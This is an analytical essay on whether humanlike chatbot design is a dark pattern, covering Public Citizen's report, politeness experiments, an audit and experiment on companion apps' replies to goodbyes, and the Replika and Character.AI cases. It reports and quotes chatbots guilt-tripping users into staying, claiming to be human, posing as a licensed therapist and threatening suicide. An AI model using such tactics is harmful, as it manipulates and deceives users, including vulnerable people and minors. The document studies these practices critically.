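# Humanlike chatbot design as a dark pattern

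## Public Citizen's case against humanlike chatbots

Humanlike, or anthropomorphic, chatbot design makes a conversational program seem to have a person's identity, feelings, body or social role. A chatbot may refer to itself as "I", profess affection, pause as if typing, or bring up something the user mentioned weeks ago. Some companies sell these qualities as the main product, in companion apps that offer ongoing friendship or romance. Others include them in a search engine or shopping assistant. Critics classify such features as a dark pattern, a design that benefits the company by steering users against their own interests. That charge combines several claims, because a feature that deceives people doesn't necessarily keep them online longer, and longer use isn't necessarily harmful.

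On 26 September 2023, the US consumer group Public Citizen published Rick Claypool's *Chatbots Are Not People*, an early and detailed version of the charge. Claypool, a research director at the group, builds on an observation decades older than today's language models that people respond socially to machines that converse, even very simple ones.

### Social responses to computers

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a professor at MIT, built ELIZA, a program that picked keywords out of what a user typed and turned them into a reply, often a question. Weizenbaum was disturbed by how quickly people formed a relationship with it, and wrote that brief contact with a fairly simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to read understanding and feeling into a program that converses is now called the ELIZA effect.

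Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford tested for a tendency similar to the one Weizenbaum had observed, in a controlled experiment published in 1994. They started from the social rule that people judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks than when a third party does. A computer presented students with facts about American culture, tested them, and then scored the test while praising its own performance as a tutor. The students then rated the computer, some on the same machine and others on an identical machine elsewhere or on paper. On the study's index, the same-machine group averaged 5.6 and the other-machine group 4.5, with about ten people in each. In debriefing, the participants firmly denied believing that computers have feelings. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) concluded, "People are polite to computers, too," and extended the finding to media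 in general. They argued that the response is automatic and persists despite experience, because human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially.

Almost thirty years later, Heyselaar (2023) followed the original scripts with 132 participants and did not find the effect, as both groups averaged 5.7. The paper was titled *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, after the "Computers Are Social Actors" theory that grew out of the Stanford work. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them, as computers with any social behaviour were in the early 1990s. Heyselaar also raises the possibility that participants were polite on both computers because people now assume that machines share data over a network. The original study had only ten people per group, so it could easily have overstated the effect.

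Researchers disagree about what this implies for chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, an August 2026 paper, predicts that the social response will hold for chatbots built on large language models, because they are still new and send richer social cues than a desktop computer could. *One size fits all?*, a robot study from January 2026, supports Heyselaar, as its participants did not show robots the consideration people show one another. Claypool, writing six weeks before Heyselaar's paper came out, presents the politeness experiment as especially striking evidence. It now looks like weak evidence, and if the novelty explanation is right, the response to chatbots may also fade as people get used to them.

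### What counts as a dark pattern

Harry Brignull, a user experience designer, coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for tricks in websites and apps that "make you do things that you didn't mean to", such as buying or signing up for something. A typical example is a countdown timer on a special offer that restarts when it reaches zero. The term's meaning has since broadened. Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, compared 19 definitions from research, regulation and law and found no common core. Eight require that the designer intended the effect. Mathur and colleagues offer several perspectives instead of a single definition. One of these, individual welfare, does not require intent and treats as a dark pattern any interface that alters the user's choices, or how it presents them, to the designer's benefit and at the expense of the user's welfare.

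Other researchers define dark patterns by intent. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) do so in *DECEPTICON*, a study of how dark patterns steer AI agents on the web, because otherwise nothing separates a dark pattern from clumsy design. *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (2026) makes the same distinction, using the older word "anti-pattern" for flaws that come from a designer's ignorance or inexperience. California's privacy law instead classifies an interface by its effect on the user's autonomy, "regardless of a business's intent". Havinen, Silvennoinen and Mäenpää (2026), in *A Critical Review on Designer Intent in Implementing Deceptive Patterns*, found that researchers on both sides mostly assert their position without evidence. The few studies that ask designers why they use such patterns report pressure from managers and clients, lack of skill, and sometimes a wish to help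 the user. Havinen and colleagues also allow that a technology might give rise to such a pattern without anyone intending it.

A language model can sound human without anyone intending it to, because it learns from text in which people write "I", hold opinions and describe their feelings. Humanlike talk therefore turns up in its output unless someone trains it out. Under a definition that requires intent, such a chatbot might not be a dark pattern. Claypool answers that leaving the talk in is also a choice. Companies already pay contractors to suppress the abusive language that a model picks up from the same text, and they could treat its claims to feelings and opinions in the same way. This answer works well for features that a company knows about and can remove, but less well for conversation itself. Claypool grants that exchange in ordinary language is inherently humanizing and that it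 may be impossible for any company to eliminate its pull entirely.

### Features, deceptions and motives

Claypool lists nine features that raise the risk of people taking a chatbot for something like a person:

- first-person pronouns;
- chat boxes that look like those of a messaging app;
- hesitations such as "um", or a pause before the next word;
- spoken output, especially in a voice with a recognizable age, gender or accent;
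- avatars with faces, bodies or limbs;
- expressions of emotion, emojis included;
- personality traits;
- personal opinions, including the phrase "I think";
- anecdotes that imply a life outside the program.

Public Citizen's case leaves out persistent memory, a stored record of earlier conversations that the chatbot draws on in later ones. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, consider such memory critical to companion apps. They argue that when a program recalls birthdays and the names of relatives, at least some users may apply the norms of friendship to it.

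The middle part of Claypool's report sorts the dangers into six kinds. The most obvious is a chatbot that passes for a human being, like "Brenda", a property company's sales chatbot that output "I'm real!" when customers questioned it. A friendly manner can also lead people to underestimate a system, for instance one that estimates their age or mood from their voice while they chat. In three other kinds, users may come to believe that the chatbot is a self-aware individual, that it has emotions and a personality, or that it has the knowledge of a doctor or therapist. The last is that a chatbot's company may displace the company of people, which Claypool illustrates mainly with the companion app Replika. This harm doesn't require deception, because a lonely user could understand exactly what the product is and still end up lonelier.

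Claypool accepts some humanlike features, such as a GPS device's human voice, which lets drivers hear directions while they watch the road. Claypool considers a design low-risk when it makes a product more useful and deceives people as little as possible about what the product can do. A high-risk design adds little or no usefulness, can persuade users that the system has human qualities it lacks, and lets the company exploit that belief.

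Public Citizen argues that companies build high-risk features to make money. People spend longer with a chatbot they like and tell more to one they trust, and companies can use what they learn to improve advertising or train a more convincing chatbot. CarynAI, a virtual girlfriend modelled on a social media influencer, cost a dollar a minute and took in more than $100,000 in its first week. Microsoft expected more humanlike answers in its Bing search engine to attract users and, with them, advertisers. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, said it would use the billions of messages people had sent to its free chatbot to refine its advertising strategy.

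The same report also contains evidence of some companies limiting humanlike features. After an early Bing chatbot generated declarations of love to a *New York Times* reporter, Microsoft capped the length of conversations and toned down the emotion, despite complaints from some users. Google seemed to be keeping "I" out of its conversational search page. The accompanying press release, Public Citizen's *Human-Like A.I. Is Deceptive and Dangerous*, therefore overstates the case in saying that companies are "deliberately maximizing all of these features". Claypool's evidence supports the milder claim that companies have a strong incentive to do so and that some act on it.

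### The argument in four premises

Claypool does not set the argument out in steps, but it comes to this:

1. People respond socially to humanlike cues, even when they know better.
2. The cues add little to what the product does.
3. Companies profit from the response.
4. The response leaves users misled or worse off.

Much of the support for the first and third premises comes from market research. A 2014 study found that people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a voice, even though the voice did not make the car more capable. A 2020 study of assistants such as Alexa and Siri found that humanlike features made them more enjoyable to use, which made people more likely to adopt them. In an experiment from 2000, people disclosed more about themselves to a computer that seemed to share information about itself. Claypool acknowledges that this research "mostly predates" large language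 models and reasons that more fluent systems must have stronger effects. This extrapolation is plausible, but Heyselaar's result is a reason to doubt that effects carry over from one generation of technology to the next. Later experiments have measured engagement with language-model chatbots directly.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the product. An "um" in the voice of a program that books restaurant tables does not help with the booking. Customers of a companion app, though, are paying for warmth, so it is hard to call warmth useless there. The GPS contrast doesn't settle how to judge a feature that is both very useful to the person who wants it and very likely to mislead, such as a companion app's expressions of affection.

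Claypool's ten policy demands mostly address the fourth premise. They would ban programs that pose as humans in commerce, restrict avatars, emojis and first-person pronouns, and forbid humanlike AI from marketing to people under 18 or collecting data on them. Chatbots would have to carry repeated reminders that they are machines incapable of emotion. Companies could not exploit depression or grief to keep people engaged, and would have to report how much time users spend. The remaining demands cover data security, safety tests before release, advance approval for health-related products, and penalties up to a complete ban on developing AI. Public Citizen has since written a model state law.

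The press release suggests one small redesign, in which a chatbot would call itself "this model" instead of "I". But in the Stanford experiment, students in the early 1990s were polite to a computer that displayed no emotion and called itself "this computer", never "I". Changing the pronoun would therefore not be enough to stop the social response, unless the Stanford result was a fluke, in which case Claypool loses a favourite piece of evidence for the first premise.

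### Can an informed user be deceived?

The hardest problem for the claim that humanlike design deceives is that most people who open a chatbot app know they are talking to software. Claypool counts a system as deceptive if it is capable of "systematically inducing false beliefs in users", even if it has no goals of its own. Mathur and colleagues use nearly the same test for deceptive interfaces, and count omissions as well as misstatements. For the claim to hold for informed users, humanlike design must give them some other false belief.

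The mistaken belief could be about the machine itself. Google fired the engineer Blake Lemoine in 2022 after he publicly claimed that one of its chatbots was sentient, and Replika told reporters that it heard almost every day from users who believed the same of their chatbots. Lemoine certainly knew he was dealing with a program. Someone who knows this won't think "there is a person typing" but could still think "this program cares about me". An "AI" label corrects only the first belief, which is why Claypool considers California's existing bot disclosure law too weak.

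Other users respond without holding this belief, as the Stanford students apparently did. To explain their response, Claypool uses the term "dishonest anthropomorphism", which comes from Brenda Leong and the philosopher Evan Selinger and refers to design that abuses people's tendency to respond to humanlike things as if they were human. Leong and Selinger write that people may know they are dealing with a machine and still feel inclined to treat it as a person; "perhaps they are powerless to behave otherwise". They explicitly distinguish this from tricking someone into a misunderstanding.

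The contrast is a problem for Claypool because, by the report's own standard, there is no deception without a false belief. "Manipulation" fits better, since philosophers use it for influence that subverts a person's decision-making, and some hold that it can happen openly. Humanlike design could still be a dark pattern, because many recognized dark patterns don't deceive. In "confirmshaming", for example, the button for declining an offer carries a line meant to make the user feel guilty, and nothing is hidden. But a charge of manipulation requires different evidence. The critic has to show that the social response changes what people do and that the change leaves them worse off, and slightly kinder answers on a questionnaire fall far short of showing that.

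Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, propose grading humanlike design in place of a simple verdict. Their scale goes by what a system claims about itself:

| Level | What the system claims | Example | When it might be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing humanlike | A plain robot vacuum cleaner | Routine machines |
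| 1 | Humanlike manner, with open reminders that it is a machine | An assistant for looking things up | The standard for most uses |
| 2 | Agency, through "I" and apparent intentions, with no correction | An exercise coach that cheers the user on | Only with a strong reason, such as better learning |
| 3 | Emotions, desires or a lasting self | Replika, which claims to "love" and "miss" its users | Rare cases, such as preventing a suicide |

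Informed consent is a condition at every level. Babel and colleagues do not require intent and count unintentional design as deception too, which is hard to reconcile with their definition of deception as a deliberate act.

Claypool's analysis and the scale lead to different judgments of ChatGPT's stock disclaimer from 2023, which stated that "I" have no goals, emotions or beliefs. Claypool calls the disclaimer subtly deceptive because the pronoun implies the mind that the sentence denies. On the scale, it would rate level 1, the recommended standard. Babel and colleagues suggest that a single corrective remark can bring a level 3 system back down to level 1, but they also cite an argument that false beliefs about chatbots can persist in people who know what they are talking to. The scale measures how candid a product is, so finding out what users believe requires asking them.

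### Fiction, and the question of feeling

Another objection is that many users know the chatbot is not a person and enjoy the fiction, and that they are no more deceived than someone who weeps over a novel. Claypool partly concedes this, describing users who enjoyed goading the early Bing chatbot into tantrums and allowing that such play might be fun. The reply is that a mass-market product also reaches people who are easily drawn in. Claypool's example is a Belgian man who died by suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on the app Chai that sent him messages of love and jealousy. A single death cannot show how common such harm is, and there is no way to know what would have happened without the chatbot. The reply also supports protecting particular groups, above all children, more than it supports taking the fiction away from everyone. Still, the fiction defence addresses only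 what users believe, not whether an app uses the story to keep them talking longer.

Claypool's report states without qualification that language models cannot feel emotions, and that they produce emotional language because their training text is full of it. The training text explains where the words come from, but it does not prove that the models cannot feel. Babel and colleagues describe themselves as agnostic about AI sentience, but this is inconsistent with their calling artificial selfhood, for now, "an explicit lie". Leibo and colleagues set the question of consciousness aside and argue that a user who treats an AI as a person may come to feel obligations towards it, which a company can exploit whatever the AI's status turns out to be.

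Even if it is an open question whether chatbots have feelings, it seems a chatbot's claim to have them could still mislead if the company tuned the claim for its effect. Suppose a company tests several greetings and keeps "I missed you" because it brings the most people back. The program would produce that sentence whether or not it had missed anybody, so a user who takes it as a report of an inner state is mistaken about why the words appeared, even if the chatbot did miss them. This version of the deception premise is narrower than Claypool's and easier to defend, but it requires evidence of how the company chose the words, which makes something close to intent relevant again. A phrase that merely carried over from the training text is no better as evidence of feeling, but then the complaint against the company is only that it failed to correct the phrase.

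The same reasoning counts against one of the ten demands, a compulsory notice that the chatbot is incapable of emotion. If nobody knows whether a system feels anything, this notice is no more based on evidence than a scripted declaration of love. A notice that the chatbot's words are not evidence of feeling would be accurate whether or not the system has feelings.

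## Which humanlike features keep people talking

The best evidence that a chatbot's social manner changes what people do comes from the end of the conversation. Users can leave by just closing the app, but some say goodbye first, which signals that they are about to leave while the software can still respond. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three sets of chatbot conversations for farewells and found them in between 11.5% and 23% of conversations, and more often in long ones.

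### How companion apps answer a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues audited six companion apps by sending 200 goodbyes to each. In each conversation, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a farewell such as "It's time for me to head out". Two coders marked the replies that tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by appealing to guilt, promising something still to come, or ignoring the goodbye.

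Such replies appeared in 59% of cases at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.ai and 13.5% at Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, had none. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. Press reports of 43% come from an earlier version of the paper.

The audit can't show who is responsible for the replies that try to keep users talking. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and Character.ai advertises that users create its characters, so a possessive character might be following its creator's description. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from the developers' instructions or emerge from how companies train the models, which matters if a dark pattern requires intent. Flourish shows that a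 companion chatbot can let users end a conversation without trying to keep them there.

### What the replies did

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot running on GPT-4. They then told each participant to say goodbye, and Jessie gave one of six replies. Participants could then leave by pressing a button or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The table gives the averages, with multiples of the plain-goodbye average in brackets.

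| Tactic | Jessie's reply | Further messages | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day" | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hook | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 (15.7×) | 98 (6.1×) |
| Restraint | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave", then "No, you're not going." | 1.59 (6.9×) | 63 (4.0×) |
| Demand for an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 (6.3×) | 55 (3.5×) |
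| Complaint about leaving early | "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 0.98 (4.3×) | 43 (2.7×) |
| Plea of need | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 (4.0×) | 42 (2.6×) |

All five tactics kept people talking. The paper's "up to 14x" is the increase in messages over the plain goodbye, so the hook drew almost 16 times as many. The ratio is this large partly because people wrote almost nothing after a plain goodbye. The hook added about three messages and 82 seconds to a 15-minute chat. Some of this increase is to be expected, since the obvious reply to "I want to say one more thing" is to ask what it is.

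After they finished chatting, participants rated how they had felt when the reply arrived. Curiosity statistically explained the hook's effect on time, messages and words. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words in all five groups but none of the extra time, which fits people typing a quick retort and leaving. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of these effects. In giving these ratings, participants may have been making sense of what they had already done, so the evidence for why the lines worked is weaker than the evidence that they worked.

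The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely. After several pleas from the chatbot, one participant reassured it with "You have been more than enough". Another responded to the grab on the arm by offering to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST". This resembles the politeness in the 1994 Stanford experiment, except that here being polite took up people's time. But nobody compared these replies with how people answer a less humanlike program, and some of the courtesy may just be habit.

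In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hook worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a fifteen-minute one. People don't seem to need much of a bond with the chatbot for it to work, although such short chats can't show how it affects those who have spent months with a companion.

A final experiment tested whether these replies could hurt the company. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a goodbye exchange from a made-up app and asked how they would react as customers. On a 100-point scale, the intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after the plea of need and 74 after the grab. After the hook, which had kept people longest, it averaged 43, no different from the neutral reply. People rated the hook as more manipulative than the neutral reply but didn't hold it against the company, though they were only imagining themselves as customers.

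If companies tune their chatbots' replies to maximize time spent, hooks should therefore be the most common tactic. In the audit, hooks made up only about 16% of the manipulative replies, while complaints that the user was leaving too early, one of the two weakest tactics, made up 34%. This comparison is rough because the experiment tested only one line per tactic. Still, it suggests that the companies had not optimized their apps' replies to goodbyes for time spent, or had done it badly.

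These results complicate the case against humanlike design in particular. "I exist solely for you" expresses the most human need of the five lines, yet it had the smallest effect. The hook expresses no feeling, and a shopping site could use much the same trick in a pop-up. People who got the plain goodbye were also talking to Jessie, a chatbot with a name and a companion's manner. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of manipulative lines and can't show whether people would have left sooner if Jessie had been less humanlike. Humanlike design may matter earlier on, because a chatbot can only exploit a goodbye if the user feels inclined to say one.

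### Claimed feelings and the word "I"

Saying "I" lets a chatbot phrase replies in the ordinary way, and claiming to have feelings adds the warmth that some customers want. The experiments on these features test them together rather than one at a time.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,400 people in six countries chatted with versions of GPT-4o. The most humanlike version had a human name and emoji, wrote informally at varying speeds, expressed warmth and asked follow-up questions. The least humanlike was quick, neutral and factual. People sent slightly more messages to the humanlike version, a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, but they did not entrust more points to it in a game that measured trust.

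The humanlike version also wrote more, which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think may have led users to write more, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the human manner. Results varied by country. Brazilians became more engaged, while Japanese participants were less inclined to use the chatbot again when it had the humanlike styling without the extra warmth. These differences are tentative because each version had about 100 participants per country. The researchers also told the chatbot not to deceive anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about chatbots that claim to have feelings.

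Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a longer trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", which covered simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, humour, personality and signs of interest in the user.

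At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People found a moderate setting most appealing, and the strongest put them off. Relationship-seeking made no difference to how helpful people found the chatbot, which supports Claypool's premise that such cues add little to what a product does. Yet after the month, people who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions said they were about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future.

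The trial couldn't show whether warmth makes people stay longer, because the researchers fixed the schedule and paid participants to attend. They also ran their own goodbye test, in which participants could spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot. Of those who had talked to it for a month, 44% did so. The moderately warm version drew the most goodbyes, but the coldest also drew many, and on average the warm versions drew no more than the cold ones.

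Neither experiment varied a chatbot's use of "I" or its claims to have feelings separately from other features, and there seems to be no good test of how either one affects the time people spend talking to it.

### Typing delays

Some chatbots delay their replies and show moving dots, as if somebody were typing. The dots are useful when the program is still working, because the user then knows to wait. A delay that the company adds on purpose mostly changes the user's impression of the reply.

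*Faster is Not Always Better* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2018) found that delaying a chatbot's replies, by an amount adjusted to each message, made it seem more human and left people more satisfied. People don't have to mistake the chatbot for a person to respond this way, since participants in such experiments knew they were talking to a bot (*Beyond Words*, 2025). But the effect may depend on novelty. *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2022) found that response time affected people who had used a chatbot before differently from people who had not, which fits Heyselaar's novelty explanation. Tsiakas and Schneegass, who tested ways of explaining a delay to users, describe the earlier findings as inconclusive.

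In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people writing or advice tasks with an LLM chatbot that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each reply. The length of the wait did not change how people used the chatbot, but those who waited 2 seconds found its answers less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer did. Participants often took the pause for deliberation. An artificial delay can therefore mislead people about the quality of an answer without making them use the product more. However, these were work tasks, and nobody seems to have run a good test of whether delays keep people on a companion app.

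### Persistent memory

Persistent memory typically works by adding notes on past chats to the model's input. This saves users from repeatedly explaining things like an allergy or family situation, but it can also make a chatbot seem to care. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), one young woman said her AI companion would suddenly bring up a small detail from days earlier, which made her feel it had "genuinely remembered".

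The best test of memory comes from the trial by Kirk and colleagues, who gave it to a random half of their participants' chatbots. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, people gave an average rating of 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. But memory did not make the chatbot more engaging, likeable or helpful. It made people see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend, by 3 points, and AI in general as slightly more conscious.

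Part of the reason may be that a warm manner can make a chatbot seem to have a memory. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, the relationship-seeking versions still scored 13 points higher for seeming to remember. The result counts against the idea that memory quickly draws people in. But a month of short, paid conversations is too brief to test for a slower effect, in which someone stays with an app because leaving would mean losing a companion that holds years of shared history.

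### One reply, feature by feature

The reply below is an invented example. It answers a user who has just written that they are leaving to study, and each row removes one more humanlike feature.

| Feature removed | What is left |
|---|---|
| None | Three seconds of typing dots, then: "I've missed you! I was so worried about your chemistry exam on Friday. I think you should reread chapter 4. Before you go, there's something I have to tell you." |
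| Typing delay | The same words, immediately |
| Hook | "I've missed you! I was so worried about your chemistry exam on Friday. I think you should reread chapter 4." |
| Claimed feelings | "Your chemistry exam is on Friday. I think you should reread chapter 4." |
| First person | "Your chemistry exam is on Friday. Rereading chapter 4 would help." |
| Memory | "Good luck with your studying." |

The advice remains until the last row, because the program needs memory to know which exam is coming up. The hook has the strongest evidence of keeping people in a conversation, and the student loses nothing when it is removed. Someone who opened the app for company would miss the affection, though, and might find the fifth row rather bleak.

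### How common the features are

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, lists 37 dark patterns in chatbots. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) recorded what a new user would encounter in Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in November 2025. They counted 276 dark patterns across the five apps and, separately, 171 instances of anthropomorphism.

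The two numbers measure different things. Many of the 276 are familiar from other apps, such as a large "subscribe" button next to a tiny "X" for declining. The 171 include 61 suggestions that a character has emotions, hunger or other inner states, and 46 that it can act in the physical world, for instance by going out for coffee. Paradot had 58 instances of anthropomorphism and Linky had 18. The counts depend on the researchers' judgement of what to include. Rauh and colleagues used a definition of dark patterns that doesn't require intent.

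Sometimes the apps use the human qualities to sell. Replika shows the companion's avatar behind its subscription screens. Paradot announces that a character has formed memories, then offers an upgrade to users who click on those memories. When the researchers told Nomi's chatbot that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, it replied, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply".

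In *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) reviewed 30 companion apps and found two with exit screens on which the companion pleads with the user to stay and suggests that leaving would be "cruel". Replika's account deletion screen shows the companion with its arms crossed and the words "Is this the end?" Such screens are rarer than manipulative chat replies but better evidence of intent, because someone has to design a screen, whereas a model might generate a reply that nobody planned. Brigham and colleagues still call anthropomorphism only a "potential" dark pattern, because too little is known about how it affects users.

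Chen and Hiniker studied longer relationships, interviewing 16 young adults who had dated an AI companion and collecting chat excerpts from most of them. Participants described companions that ended each message with another question and kept asking for proof of love. One woman's companion, a character on Character.AI, threatened suicide when she wanted to break up. Another woman's arguments with her AI boyfriend quickly used up her free daily messages, and she then had to pay to make up with him. Some of the 16 had already posted publicly about their relationships, so their accounts can't show how common such experiences are. But they do describe how these features affect people who are already attached, which experiments have barely tested.

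## Replika and Character.AI

Some users of Replika and Character.AI have spent months or years with a chatbot, much longer than the experiments lasted. Replika gives each user one lasting companion, while Character.AI offers millions of characters, mostly made by other users. Both companies have abruptly restricted their products after complaints about harm, and users' reactions give some idea of how attached they had become.

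### Replika

The US company Luka, founded by Eugenia Kuyda, launched Replika in 2017. Its website calls it "The AI companion who cares", and users can set it up as a friend, romantic partner or mentor. As Chow (2025) reported in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*, the companions have backstories with families and past relationships, and keep a "diary" of supposed thoughts and feelings. Luka advertises that users forget they are talking to an AI.

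Luka's internal research found that heavy users tended to be struggling with problems such as bipolar disorder, terminal illness, divorce or the loss of a job, according to a Harvard business case study. Claypool (2026) cites the case study in *Counterfeit Companionship*, Public Citizen's later report on companion apps. Executives and investors considered turning Replika into a mental health app but decided against it. Kuyda spoke of the "health and PR risks of catering to people on the edge".

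On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, issued an urgent order (*Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*) barring Replika's developer, Luka, from processing the data of people in Italy, mainly because nothing kept children off the app. Luka blocked Replika in Italy. Around the same time, it removed erotic roleplay for users in other countries, which the order had not required.

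Many users were distraught and described their companions as "cold" or "lobotomized". PC Gamer, in *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial*, quoted one user who called what remained of a companion "a brain damaged husk Luka keeps alive to lure me back". A moderator of the Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide prevention resources. A Harvard Business School study, which Claypool cites, found "negative reactions typical of losing a partner in human relationships", including mourning and worse mental health. These reactions are good evidence that the attachments were strong and that a company can hurt people by altering a companion, but they don't show that the attachments were doing harm before the change.

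In late March 2023, Luka restored erotic roleplay for some users. It told the Garante that the feature was available to people who had been active on 1 February, but not to newer users. For Italy, the company later proposed a free version and a paid version that allowed romance but not sex. It argued that requiring a payment card for the paid version would also help verify users' ages.

### What the Replika cases were about

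In June 2023 the Garante agreed to let Replika return to Italy on six conditions, which covered the privacy policy, age checks, users' data rights and a way to report inappropriate replies. None required the companion to seem less human. In May 2025 the Garante announced a €5 million fine, based on its decision *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025*. Its notice lists an appeal as pending, and the Garante has opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model.

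In January 2025, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project filed a complaint about Replika with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. The Tech Justice Law Project's summary, *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), treats Luka's advertising and Replika's design as separate problems.

| Case | On humanlike design | On age, data and advertising |
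|---|---|---|
| Italian order, February 2023 | Features meant to improve a user's mood may raise the risks for vulnerable people | No age checks, unsuitable replies to minors, and a privacy policy that left out essentials |
| Italian decision, April 2025 | No violation found | No clear legal basis for using data, an incomplete privacy policy in English only, no age checks in February 2023 and weak ones since |
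| FTC complaint, January 2025 (allegations) | Luka makes companions seem as human as possible, which leads users into unhealthy dependence | Unproven health claims, misstated research, fake testimonials and advertisements aimed at teenagers |

The Italian case therefore only weakly supports calling humanlike design a dark pattern. The Garante restricted a very humanlike product, but its reasons would apply equally to a gambling site that let in children.

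According to Chow, the groups also allege in their FTC complaint that companions send blurred "romantic" pictures that lead to an offer of the paid version, and that such offers appear at emotional or sexual moments in a conversation. If that is right, Luka uses the relationship to sell subscriptions, which fits the definition of a dark pattern better than a warm manner alone. Replika did not respond to Chow's requests for comment. The FTC doesn't have to investigate such complaints. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had argued in 2024 that regulators should avoid "creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses".

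### Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the De Freitas who studied goodbyes) founded Character.AI in 2021. They had left Google after the company, citing its safety and fairness policies, refused to release a chatbot they had built there. Character.AI promised "AI that feels alive", and one advertisement showed its characters as people working in an office. Shazeer thought a chatbot friend carried less risk than a chatbot doctor: "It's just entertainment, it makes things up. That's a feature."

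Claypool puts average use of Character.AI as high as 93 minutes a day, 18 minutes more than TikTok. The figure shows that the app holds people's attention, but not that it does so by seeming human, since people also spend hours on video games and novels.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February at the age of 14, after ten months on the app. In the complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), Garcia alleges that AI developers give their systems human qualities in order to blur the line between fiction and reality. An amended version, which the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) summarized in its order on the case, describes the features in more detail:

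- typing dots beside the character's name;
- stuttering, and sounds such as "Uhm" and "Heh";
- characters that insist they are real people when a user asks;
- professions of love, including messages in which a character asked Sewell to stay faithful to it.

In testimony to the US Senate in September 2025, Garcia also blamed flattery, encouragement of long conversations, and a memory that builds a psychiatric profile of each child.

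These are allegations, and Garcia makes others that have less to do with humanlike design, such as sexual content sent to a minor and a failure to warn parents. Sewell also talked to a character that presented itself as a "licensed" therapist. The Consumer Federation of America, joined by Public Citizen and 20 other groups, requested an investigation of such characters in *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025). A false licence would mislead users even if the chatbot had no personality. It would be very hard to separate the effect of a typing indicator from that of sexual roleplay or false credentials, and harder still to separate it from everything else in a teenager's life.

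Garcia alleges that a character's behavior depends mainly on Character.AI's own programming and training data, even though a user creates the character by entering a name, a description and a definition. The company might instead blame that user if the character is possessive.

The company called the death a "tragic situation" and promised new safety features for minors. In court, the defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred all of Garcia's claims, and that the app was not a "product" under product liability law. In May 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case but let most of it proceed. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a language model's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE criticized her First Amendment analysis as cursory.

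The judge allowed the product liability claims insofar as they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas expressed in it. A typing indicator is clearly part of the app, but a declaration of love is harder to classify, because the company could train the chatbot not to make one, but it is also something the chatbot expresses.

A court deciding whether to dismiss a case has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling didn't test Garcia's account. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) reported three more federal complaints that September. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others, so no court has decided whether humanlike features contributed to Sewell's death.

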